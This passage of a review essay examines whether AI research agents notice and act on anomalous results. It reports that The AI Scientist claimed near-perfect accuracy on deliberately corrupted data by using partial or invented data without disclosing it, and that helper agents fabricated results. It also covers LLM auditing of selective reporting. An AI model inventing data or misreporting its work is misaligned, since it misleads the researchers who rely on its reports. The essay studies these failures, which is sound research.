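The system can report a disappointing result when prompted to. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop, and the one that scored well enough for acceptance described a negative result. The workshop had asked for negative results, the system's prompts included that request, and people had chosen which three papers to submit.

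*The More You Automate, the Less You See* describes a more worrying case, in which the experimenters secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, so no valid method could be expected to score much above 80 or 70 per cent. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported between 97 and 100 per cent. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and some of the finished papers did not mention this. The system had the best previous score for comparison, so a jump from 80 to 100 per cent should have prompted a check.

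### What software does better than people

Automation also has advantages here, because software can log every result, repeat a run easily and read the thousandth page as carefully as the first. The AI Scientist stores the code, error messages, measurements and plots for each experiment, and it repeats experiments with different random starting points to see how much the results vary. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the lab stops and alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras remotely.

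Audits are more accurate when they include a project's logs and code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a language model was right 51 per cent of the time when it audited only the finished papers, no better than chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. With them, it caught 67 per cent of the cases of selective reporting, up from 32 per cent, but it also raised false alarms on 30 per cent of the sound projects overall. The model's instructions described each fault it was looking for, so this test has the same limit as the ones with fake radio bursts.

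A model that reads without tiring can still read uncritically. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied failures in a personal-assistant system that had 4,286 automated tests. About 70 per cent of the silent failures were found only because a person looked at the output. In the worst kind, the language model turned an error into a fluent, believable story. Model judges can worsen the problem, since those in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) rewarded agents for ignoring data that the experimenters had reversed.

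Repeating an experiment many times is good at exposing flukes but poor at exposing artefacts, because a faulty instrument or analysis will give the same wrong answer each time. The A-Lab's speed did not protect it from this sort of problem. A 2023 paper reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days, but the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

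Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that human scientists are biased too, but argue that scientists correct one another's mistakes better than a second AI system would, because two AI systems are likely to think alike. Their experiment suggests that models do think alike when proposing hypotheses, but it did not test whether they miss the same errors. People can also criticize automated research. People outside the A-Lab challenged its results, and outsiders could do the same for any pipeline that publishes its data.

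## Testing whether research agents respond to contrary results

A pipeline can keep every record and still lose an anomaly if the agent reading the data doesn't change its conclusion in response. The agent's report may not reveal this, because an agent that recalled the answer from its training can write the same report as one that analysed the data. Experimenters therefore have to change the data and see whether the answer changes. They take a question with a known answer and plant a result that contradicts that answer, much as astronomers add fake bursts to live telescope data. Then they compare what the same agent does with and without the planted result.

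In such experiments, research agents often keep a conclusion that the data no longer support. How often this happens depends on whether the agent already knows an answer and on which responses the experimenters allow.

### Removing or reversing the evidence

The most direct test is in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, which Kate Zhang and Yuante Li published in October 2026. They took multiple-choice questions from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. The questions were about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. A single statistic calculated from the supplied files could settle only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions. In four of those, the files did not support the benchmark's answer, which left 18.

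For each question, Zhang and Li prepared three altered copies of the data:

- In the intact copy, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples. The agent's answer should stay the same.
- In the withdrawn copy, they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting a gene or a group of cells. The agent should say that the data can't settle the question.
- In the reversed copy, they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes. The agent should switch to that option.

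They recalculated the deciding statistic on every copy to check that the edit had worked. They also removed clues from the files, because an agent in an early trial had discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

Zhang and Li tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold and GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra in another. They ran each model three times on every copy. They also ran Biomni, a biomedical agent built on Sonnet 5, once per copy. None of the agents had web access.

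The Claude agents answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data, using only the question and a short background note. Shuffling the data changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude agents still earned 77 per cent of the marks. The agents said that the question could not be answered from the data in only 35 per cent of these runs, and in 84 per cent of those they gave the original answer anyway. When the data supported a different option, the agents chose it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

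### Scoring the response to evidence

Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish an answer that came from the data from one that came from memory. Zhang and Li therefore propose evidence-grounded accuracy, the share of answers that are correct and also change appropriately when the supporting data are removed or reversed. It compares runs of the same agent on three versions of the data:

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c* and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′ ]

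Here a is the agent's answer, and E, W and R are the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The correct answer to the original question is c*, and the answer the reversed data support is c′. The term flag(W) means the agent explicitly said the withdrawn data could not support an answer. Pr is the share of runs that meet all three conditions.

One question asked which gene researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. In the original data PECAM1 is the most distinctive of the four in endothelial cells, so c* is PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 to make the withdrawn copy. For the reversed copy they swapped its values with those of PAX7 in every cell, so c′ is PAX7. The agents completed 16 sets of runs:

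| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but says the data cannot decide | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| 11 (all the others) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

All 16 runs answered this question correctly, but evidence-grounded accuracy is only 3 out of 16 (19 per cent). The two GPT-5.6-Terra runs could have reached PECAM1 by elimination, since the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells. In one of the 11 remaining runs, Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

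Over all 18 questions, every agent scored much lower on this measure than on accuracy:

| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
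| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude models average 41 per cent. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. This is partly because it sometimes changed its answer after the evidence disappeared but didn't say that anything was missing, which still counts under the formula. Under a stricter version that requires the agent to say that evidence is missing, every agent scores between 17 and 28 per cent.

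### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might ignore reversed data because it can't analyse them or because it has already learned the usual answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, in both the data and the text. The agents could still do the same analysis, but they could no longer use what they had learned about each gene.

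The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed (94 to 91 per cent). The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58 to 93 per cent, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent. The agents could therefore read the reversed data correctly, but familiar names had made them less likely to follow it.

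Prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation, because codes also remove other clues that names provide. On the full set of questions, agents followed reversed data about as often when they had answered correctly without data (62 per cent) as when they hadn't (57 per cent). If prior knowledge were the only obstacle, the first figure should be clearly lower than the second.

Still, agents in the experiment responded least to the data when they recognised the genes. This is a weakness in a pipeline meant to make discoveries, because a real result that contradicts familiar biology could be especially valuable.

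### Repairing a system without finding the fault

Agents can also miss contrary evidence when they have no prior knowledge of the system they are studying. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated organisms with invented gene names. Each organism had 20 genes, three external signals, three measurable traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block gene activity, switch on signals and observe the traits. It could run at most 31 experiments, and it had to name the fault before it could propose a repair.

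All seven models were better at repairing the organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but scored 55 and 35 per cent respectively on diagnosis. This is possible because changing a gene further along the chain can compensate for a fault without removing it. A pipeline that scored these agents only on whether the organism recovered would have given both full marks.

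Because the organisms were simulated, Gogleva and colleagues could calculate the result of every experiment under every possible fault. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments could identify the fault. In many organisms, a different fault would at first have produced the same symptoms, so the agent needed an experiment that would give different results for the two faults. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91 per cent of the relevant sessions, but named the right fault in only 30 per cent of those sessions. They ran a median of 16 more experiments after first obtaining this evidence, so they usually had plenty of time to use it. In one session, three experiments in a row counted against the gene G008, but the agent still concluded that G008 was at fault.

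Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models records of earlier sessions, with different amounts of help. When the models were given the two possible faults and what each predicted for every experiment, they chose correctly 88 to 100 per cent of the time. With the same results and faults but no predictions, they chose correctly 51 to 74 per cent of the time. The models could therefore find a decisive result in a long record and revise their conclusions, but they struggled to work out the predictions themselves. This supports Kuhn's point that noticing an anomaly requires a precise expectation.

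The models also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into uninformative results. When a result fitted both explanations about equally well, they recognised that it was uninformative only 30 to 53 per cent of the time and otherwise favoured one explanation. In a related test, they abandoned their hypothesis after an uninformative result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model. Simply telling an agent to revise its beliefs more readily could therefore make it respond to noise.

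Agents that tested the true cause by both raising and lowering it diagnosed it correctly in 71 per cent of sessions, compared with 4 per cent for agents that did only one. Running both tests may make the evidence easier to interpret, but agents that already suspect the right gene may also be more likely to run both.

### Planting false results in a simulated project

*InquiTree*, which the psychologist Shaoyang Cui published in June 2026, tests whether agents question a false result during a series of studies. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into maps of linked questions, studies and results. An agent proposes a question and a study, and the software returns the result from the paper or, at a rate Cui controls, a plausible false result that contradicts it. The agent must then repeat the study, explore a new question or draw a conclusion. Cui counted a false result as spotted only if the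 agent immediately asked to repeat the study.

The models often failed to challenge false results. When Cui showed them the false results on their own and asked whether the results were scientifically valid, many models answered correctly only about half the time. During the simulated project, the share they spotted could be even lower. Cui attributes the drop to "cognitive tunneling", in which an agent trying to keep a long project coherent has less capacity to question results.

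The drop may instead reflect greater caution about asking for a repeat. Agents rarely asked to repeat a study whose result was true, so their requests were informative even if they made few of them. If one result in ten is false, and an agent asks to repeat 30 per cent of the false results and 2 per cent of the true ones, about 63 per cent of its requests will concern false results. An agent that decided by tossing a coin would catch half the false results, but only 10 per cent of its requests would concern them, the same as their share of all results, so its requests would not help anyone decide what to check.

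Cui's instructions also required the false results to be subtle enough to deceive. An agent that accepts one may have had no good reason to doubt it. A neuroscientist might have accepted it too, but Cui did not test any neuroscientists.

### Ignored evidence in ordinary runs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for the same failures without planting anything. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times. The tasks came from eight areas of science and included identifying dissolved metals, working out the structure of a molecule and operating an atomic force microscope.

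The best-known figures come from a much smaller set of 626 traces, step-by-step records of what an agent thought and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and so on, then linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the hypothesis it contradicted. By these labels, agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces, never updated a belief in 71 per cent, and revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26 per cent.

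The 26 per cent is a share of all the labelled traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't show how often agents revise when they meet contrary evidence. The results for individual models allow a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41 per cent of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 per cent. If no trace showed both patterns, it revised in 41 of every 64 traces with either one, or 64 per cent, and any overlap would raise that share. The same calculation gives at least 47 per cent for GPT-4o and 62 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. The labels could capture only contradictions that were explicit in the trace, so this estimate leaves out any that the agent overlooked.

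The 68 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because a trace counts as ignoring evidence even if only one result goes unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored evidence in 81 per cent of its traces and GPT-OSS-120B in only 35 per cent, although Claude performed best on the tasks and revised its hypotheses most often. Claude also used its tools more, so it had more results to leave unused.

Using a model to label the traces may have raised the figure further. Ríos-García and colleagues told the model to leave out uncertain links, and a result with no link to a later step can count as ignored. Three experts reviewed the model's labels on 25 traces and agreed with them 95.7 per cent of the time, but reviewing existing labels is a better way to find wrong links than missing ones.

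The tasks and the models' reasoning ability explained most of the variation in success, while the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the problem. Their main comparison is too narrow to support this, because it covered only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the agent issued commands. Neither made the agent write down predictions and compare them with results. *EvoSCM* (2026) proposes a scaffold that comes closer to doing so, by keeping several competing causal models and revising them as results arrive.

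Some evidence suggests that instructions can help. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the classic puzzle of finding the rule behind a set of three numbers. Models tended to propose new sets that fitted their current guess, which can leave a wrong guess uncorrected. Two instructions that psychologists had developed for people encouraged models to test cases that could prove their guess wrong. One, for example, was to choose a set that was opposite in some way to the last one. For the six models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. For the models that answered without reasoning first, one of the instructions lowered it.

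### Comparisons with people

Most of these studies did not give people the same task, so they can show that agents fail but not that scientists would do better. *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (Ding and Li, 2025) is an early exception. In April 2024, Ding and Li asked ChatGPT-4 to work out how three genes in a simulated bacterium control the production of an enzyme, and compared it with people who had used the same simulated laboratory in a 1997 study.

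ChatGPT-4 proposed five hypotheses, while the people proposed 14 on average. It designed all 12 of its experiments at once, while the people planned theirs one at a time. It assumed that a gene called P switches on the others, as a similarly named part of the real system does. But P has no function in the simulation, and the results contradicted the hypothesis. ChatGPT-4 did not change the hypothesis or plan another experiment.

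ChatGPT-4 scored 1 out of 4 for its final explanation, while the people averaged 1.67 with a standard deviation of 1.00. This is weak support for the title's broad claim, because ChatGPT-4 scored less than one standard deviation below the human average and Ding and Li ran it only twice.

Jhaveri and colleagues report that in the psychologist Peter Wason's original 1960 experiment with the number puzzle, 21 of the 29 participants (72 per cent) eventually found the rule. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 73 per cent of games without any special instruction. The rules and time limits were different, so the similar rates don't show that the model matches people, but Wason's result shows that people also find the task hard.

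### Overlooked, noticed without action or explained away

These experiments mainly test the middle two of the four steps, noticing and following up. In nearly all of them, the experimenters made sure the contrary result was in the data, so the agents could not lose it at the recording step.

The simulated organisms provide the clearest evidence that agents overlook anomalies. The agent had the decisive result in its own record but apparently hadn't worked out that the result contradicted the favoured explanation. Many agents seem to have overlooked reversed gene data too, since Zhang and Li report that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. But the agents may have registered more than they wrote. They claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13 per cent of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84 per cent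 of those where they followed the reversed data.

Agents more often noticed that evidence had been withdrawn but didn't act on it. The median run took 49 seconds after a withdrawal, compared with 30 seconds with the original data, and the agents usually spent the extra time confirming that a gene or group was missing. Most then gave the original answer. In one run, Sonnet 5 reported that the gene TMPRSS2 was absent and described its answer as a low-confidence guess based partly on prior knowledge, but the answer received full marks on the benchmark.

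Sometimes an agent explained the anomaly away. Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 found the change, decided that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and gave "rods" as its answer. This guess was reasonable, and the agent disclosed it in a statement alongside the answer, so a reader could have followed it up. A pipeline that passed on only the answer would have lost the anomaly at the reporting stage.

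*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a less defensible case. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated artificial data and concluded that no method could exceed 85 per cent accuracy, which refuted the hypothesis it was testing. It considered whether the artificial data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed it for three reasons that did not address the question. An earlier version of its experiment, with a stronger signal, had reached 100 per cent accuracy.

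### When keeping the established answer is rational

A good scientist wouldn't reject well-established findings because of one odd dataset. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that two genes' values have been swapped by mistake, and a one in 10,000 chance that PAX7 marks endothelial cells in this tissue and PECAM1 doesn't. After seeing the reversed data, the biologist should consider a swap about ten times as likely as a discovery. In this experiment, a swap was the correct explanation, because Zhang and Li had swapped the values themselves.

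Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust such data, but give two reasons why this doesn't explain most of their results. First, most of the runs that kept the original answer did not mention a conflict, whereas a scientist who had weighed and rejected the evidence would presumably say so. Second, agents were not much better at following reversals that looked biologically ordinary. A change in the proportions of cell types shouldn't make anyone suspect a faulty file, but agents followed such changes in only 67 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent overall.

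The first reply is the stronger one for anyone building a pipeline. Prior knowledge can justify keeping the answer, but the agent should still report the conflict so that someone can check whether the file or the textbook is wrong. The objection does expose a flaw in evidence-grounded accuracy, though. An agent that keeps PECAM1 and clearly reports that the data favour PAX7 is acting as a careful scientist would, but the formula counts this as a failure. A pipeline's own test should credit that response.

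Ding and Li's result is open to the same objection, since ChatGPT-4 kept to what biologists know about the real system. The objection doesn't apply to the simulated organisms, because the invented names left the models with no established answer to stick to.

### When the format forces a choice

Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate the failure, because an agent that thinks the data are inadequate still has to pick an answer. Zhang and Li tested this by adding an "insufficient data" option. The Claude agents never chose it when the data were intact, but chose it in 57 per cent of runs where evidence had been withdrawn. The rate at which they chose the original answer fell from 77 to 31 per cent. Sonnet 5, given the same files without TMPRSS2, now declined to answer.

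The forced choice therefore explains more than half of the problem with missing evidence. It explains less of the problem with reversed evidence, where marks for the original answer fell only from 30 to 21 per cent. Reversed data still support an answer, so "insufficient" is also wrong there.

The format matters in the other studies too. In *InquiTree*, an agent that doubts a result but would rather check it with a different experiment has to choose a new question, which is scored as missing the false result. Gogleva and colleagues required a single diagnosis, although for seven of the 60 organisms no available experiment could distinguish the true fault from every alternative. Agents diagnosed only about 30 per cent of the other organisms correctly, so removing those seven would not change the main finding.

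### Which models the studies tested

Most of these studies tested models that were already old by late 2026:

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Ding and Li | ChatGPT-4, as it was in April 2024 |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), GPT-OSS-120B |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and others, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) |
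| *InquiTree* | DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (January to September 2025) |
| Gogleva and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra |

Zhang and Li's results are therefore the best guide to current agents, but they come from 18 questions that agents usually answered in about half a minute. The results show how an agent interprets one dataset but not how it handles a surprise in a long research project.

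Stronger models seem to do better when they have to work out the answer from scratch. Across all 60 simulated organisms, Opus 4.6 diagnosed 53 per cent of the faults and GPT-4o diagnosed 7 per cent. Greater ability may not help when an agent already knows the usual answer. Opus 5.5 followed reversed gene data in 59 per cent of runs (plausible range 39 to 80 per cent), and the less accurate Haiku 4.5 did so in 72 per cent (52 to 91 per cent). These ranges overlap widely because there were so few questions.

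## What agents have done with surprises in long research projects

The agents that kept familiar answers when experimenters altered the data usually spent less than a minute on each question. A research project lasts days or months, and a surprise on the first day can change the rest of the work. The evidence from longer projects is mixed. Agents working on open questions in machine learning gave up promising ideas after small tests and did little with their odd results. But agents searching viral DNA noticed a pattern that a fixed program would probably have missed.

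### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually realistic test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference but not yet public, so the agents could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and rented graphics processors. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

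One question was whether researchers can measure and adjust a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

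The agents started with reasonable ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and both dropped their most ambitious aim within ten hours. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to compare three methods. It settled on one after about five hours, when a quick test of the first method gave some positive results. The other agent tried six approaches to the alarm, rejected them all within 14 hours and never went back, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind it had been asked for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

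A failed test is an anomaly if the agent predicted success. When a prediction failed, Dunbar's biologists usually suspected their method first, but these agents tended to take the failure at face value. That is risky when the test is small. If a test would support a correct idea only 40 per cent of the time, an agent that drops the idea after one failure will wrongly reject it 60 per cent of the time. Dropping the idea only after three independent tests fail lowers that to 22 per cent. Both agents could have afforded the extra tests, because each finished with more than half its model credit unspent.

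These agents gave up new hypotheses of their own too easily, while the agents that ignored altered gene data held on to textbook answers too long. Both habits make it harder for a new idea to displace an accepted one, even though they seem like opposite mistakes.

### Why the agents did not go back

Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit too early in trial runs, and the agents still did so after the researchers added a rule to prevent it. The rule barred agents from starting to write until they had explored for 48 hours, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient.

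A reviewing agent also criticized the work, seeing only the finished draft. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. For example, it pointed out that six failed statistics do not prove that no statistic would work. The main agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

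The weak step in these projects was following up on surprises. The agents had time, money and a written account of what was wrong, so a larger budget or a better critic would probably not have been enough. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or getting locked into an early belief.

### What became of the odd results

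The personality agent did produce one counterintuitive result. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent found that the effects of training on only the style of such answers did not spread to unrelated situations. Kirgis and colleagues call the result potentially interesting, though only in a footnote.

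This is probably the same null result that had made the agent drop its planned headline, that trained traits carry over to behaviour the training did not cover. If so, the agent did follow it up by repeating the experiment on models of several sizes from two developers, but this showed only that the result was stable. The agent's own reviewer still objected to the final draft that training on a harmless tone and finding no harmful behaviour was "close to definitional". An experiment comparing style alone, harmful content alone and both together could have answered that objection. David Africa, the human reviewer, found the paper so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had found.

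The agents handled some other surprises well. Late in the project, the personality agent gave a rival method as much training as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim, so the agent changed the claim. When the other agent repeated its work on a second model, the new result seemed to reverse its negative conclusion, but the agent checked the statistics and found that the anomaly came from an error. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

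The alarm agent left its most informative test until the end. It developed its method on artificial changes to the data, where the method scored 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It didn't try the method on data that had changed in the real world until its last experiments, where the score fell to 0.60. If it had run this test in the first few days, it could have spent the rest of the week finding out why the score dropped.

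Two projects are too few to give a failure rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings. A software fault wiped one agent's working memory 14 times and the other's five times. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

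They repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's own scaffold, and most of the same problems returned. This agent used data with real-world changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and had little left when it began testing a candidate on a larger scale. An agent can therefore explore for longer and still fail to test any one idea properly.

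No human researchers worked under the same six-day limit. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, so the comparison shows that the agents fell short of a good finished paper, but it doesn't show that a person would have done better in the same time.

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

The best-known claim that agents found something unexpected comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the find in September. CRISPR is a defence bacteria use against viruses, and scientists turned it into a gene-editing tool. They first noticed it as an odd run of repeats in bacterial DNA.

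*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input. Anthropic's scientists gave them one brief, to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 949 sessions, the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

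The find came from one of the side tasks. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of an already known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and between 3 and 21 evenly spaced repeats. None of the usual CRISPR genes are nearby.

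Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats are copied into separate short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. RNA this abundant probably has a function, but nobody yet knows what the system does. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs.

Anthropic's technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, argues that ordinary search programs could not have made the discovery. Such programs sort sequences by features chosen beforehand, so they miss oddities outside those features. Experts who read the sequences can notice such oddities, but they cannot keep up with databases that double in size every four years.

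The argument is sound but limited, since programs that detect repeats have existed for decades. As with Boyajian's star, a simple rule would have found the pattern if somebody had thought to apply it. The agent's advantage was that nobody had to think of looking for repeats first. The case is good evidence that a language model can notice an anomaly in raw data and take the first steps to follow it up.

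This find is weaker evidence about pipelines with other goals. The agents were asked to find new systems, so an unusual pattern counted as success, much as heat-resistant rubber did for Goodyear. An agent told to measure how common a known enzyme is might have seen the same repeats and not investigated them. We also can't tell from one find how many oddities the agents passed over in narrowing 3,564 families to 19 reports.

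### Why some biologists called the find routine

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". One of them, Lucas Harrington, wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The article itself called the agents' contribution laboratory grunt work, but accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate science.

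The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Japanese researchers described its repeats in 1987, and it took about twenty years to show experimentally that they were part of an immune system. Most of the work came after somebody noticed the repeats, but it would not have happened if everyone had ignored them. Anthropic's agents recorded, noticed and reported an anomaly, but they have only begun the fourth step, following it up, so the anomaly is not yet a useful surprise.

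Other scientists questioned how independent the agents were. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas, who said such systems do grunt work well "when orchestrated by experts in the field". Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing".

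Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the same pattern. He had used Claude extensively for his doctorate, and his private account held unpublished drafts and analyses of these systems. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, but Anthropic denies this. Mestre told CNN he could not show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

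The dispute affects what the find shows about anomalies. If the model had somehow learned of Mestre's work, the agent may have recognised the pattern rather than noticed it afresh, and its claim in the transcript to see repeats "by eye" could not rule that out. If Mestre found the pattern independently, the agents still deserve credit for noticing it, but missing it would have done little harm to biology. His work was unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two.

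### Surprises that win the game

*AI Finds A Way* has more examples of unexpected results from AI systems, in 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the anecdotes are new first-hand accounts. The best-known example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit, which players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was there with the program's developers, recalls that some players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and people now use the move in their own play.

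A filter that rejected any move experts considered a blunder would have removed this AlphaGo move. AlphaGo kept it because it chose moves by how likely they were to win rather than how normal they looked. The collection also mentions a program that proposed quantum optics experiments. Researchers first dismissed some of them as impossible but later confirmed that they worked.

In both cases the surprise was a better way to reach a clear goal, so a pipeline with a single score would keep it, but that pipeline would have thrown out Fleming's plate. Like the famous stories about human scientists, these anecdotes don't show how often surprises are pursued.

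### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, unlike in biology or machine learning, a person or a program can check a surprising result exactly. The closest thing mathematics has to an anomaly is a counterexample to a claim that most mathematicians believed.

A counterexample is often very cheap to check. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Lander and Parkin used a computer to find four that do:

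27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so it doesn't matter how the computer found the numbers or whether the result seems plausible. Proofs are harder to check by hand, but if an agent writes one in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the question people meant to ask.

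There is no such test for an experiment, and repeating it does not rule out an artefact. The viral repeats certainly exist, but finding out what they do will take more laboratory work. The personality agent's null result was stable across several models, but its meaning remained unclear.

This difference changes how many odd ideas a pipeline can pursue. Suppose one in 1,000 is right. If each check takes a minute, a pipeline can test all 1,000 in about 17 hours. If each takes a month at the bench, a laboratory testing them one at a time would need about 83 years. A mathematical pipeline can therefore keep almost every odd idea until a checker rejects it, while a laboratory has to discard most of them on much weaker evidence.

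But exact checking does not show whether a result matters. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that after OpenAI said in September that its agents had solved a million-dollar problem, a Scientific American article asked whether it was the problem that really mattered. The Scientific American article did not argue that the solution was wrong. A proof checker can keep a surprising result from being rejected as a mistake, but someone still has to recognise that it is worth pursuing.

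## Automated alignment research and unexpected model behaviour

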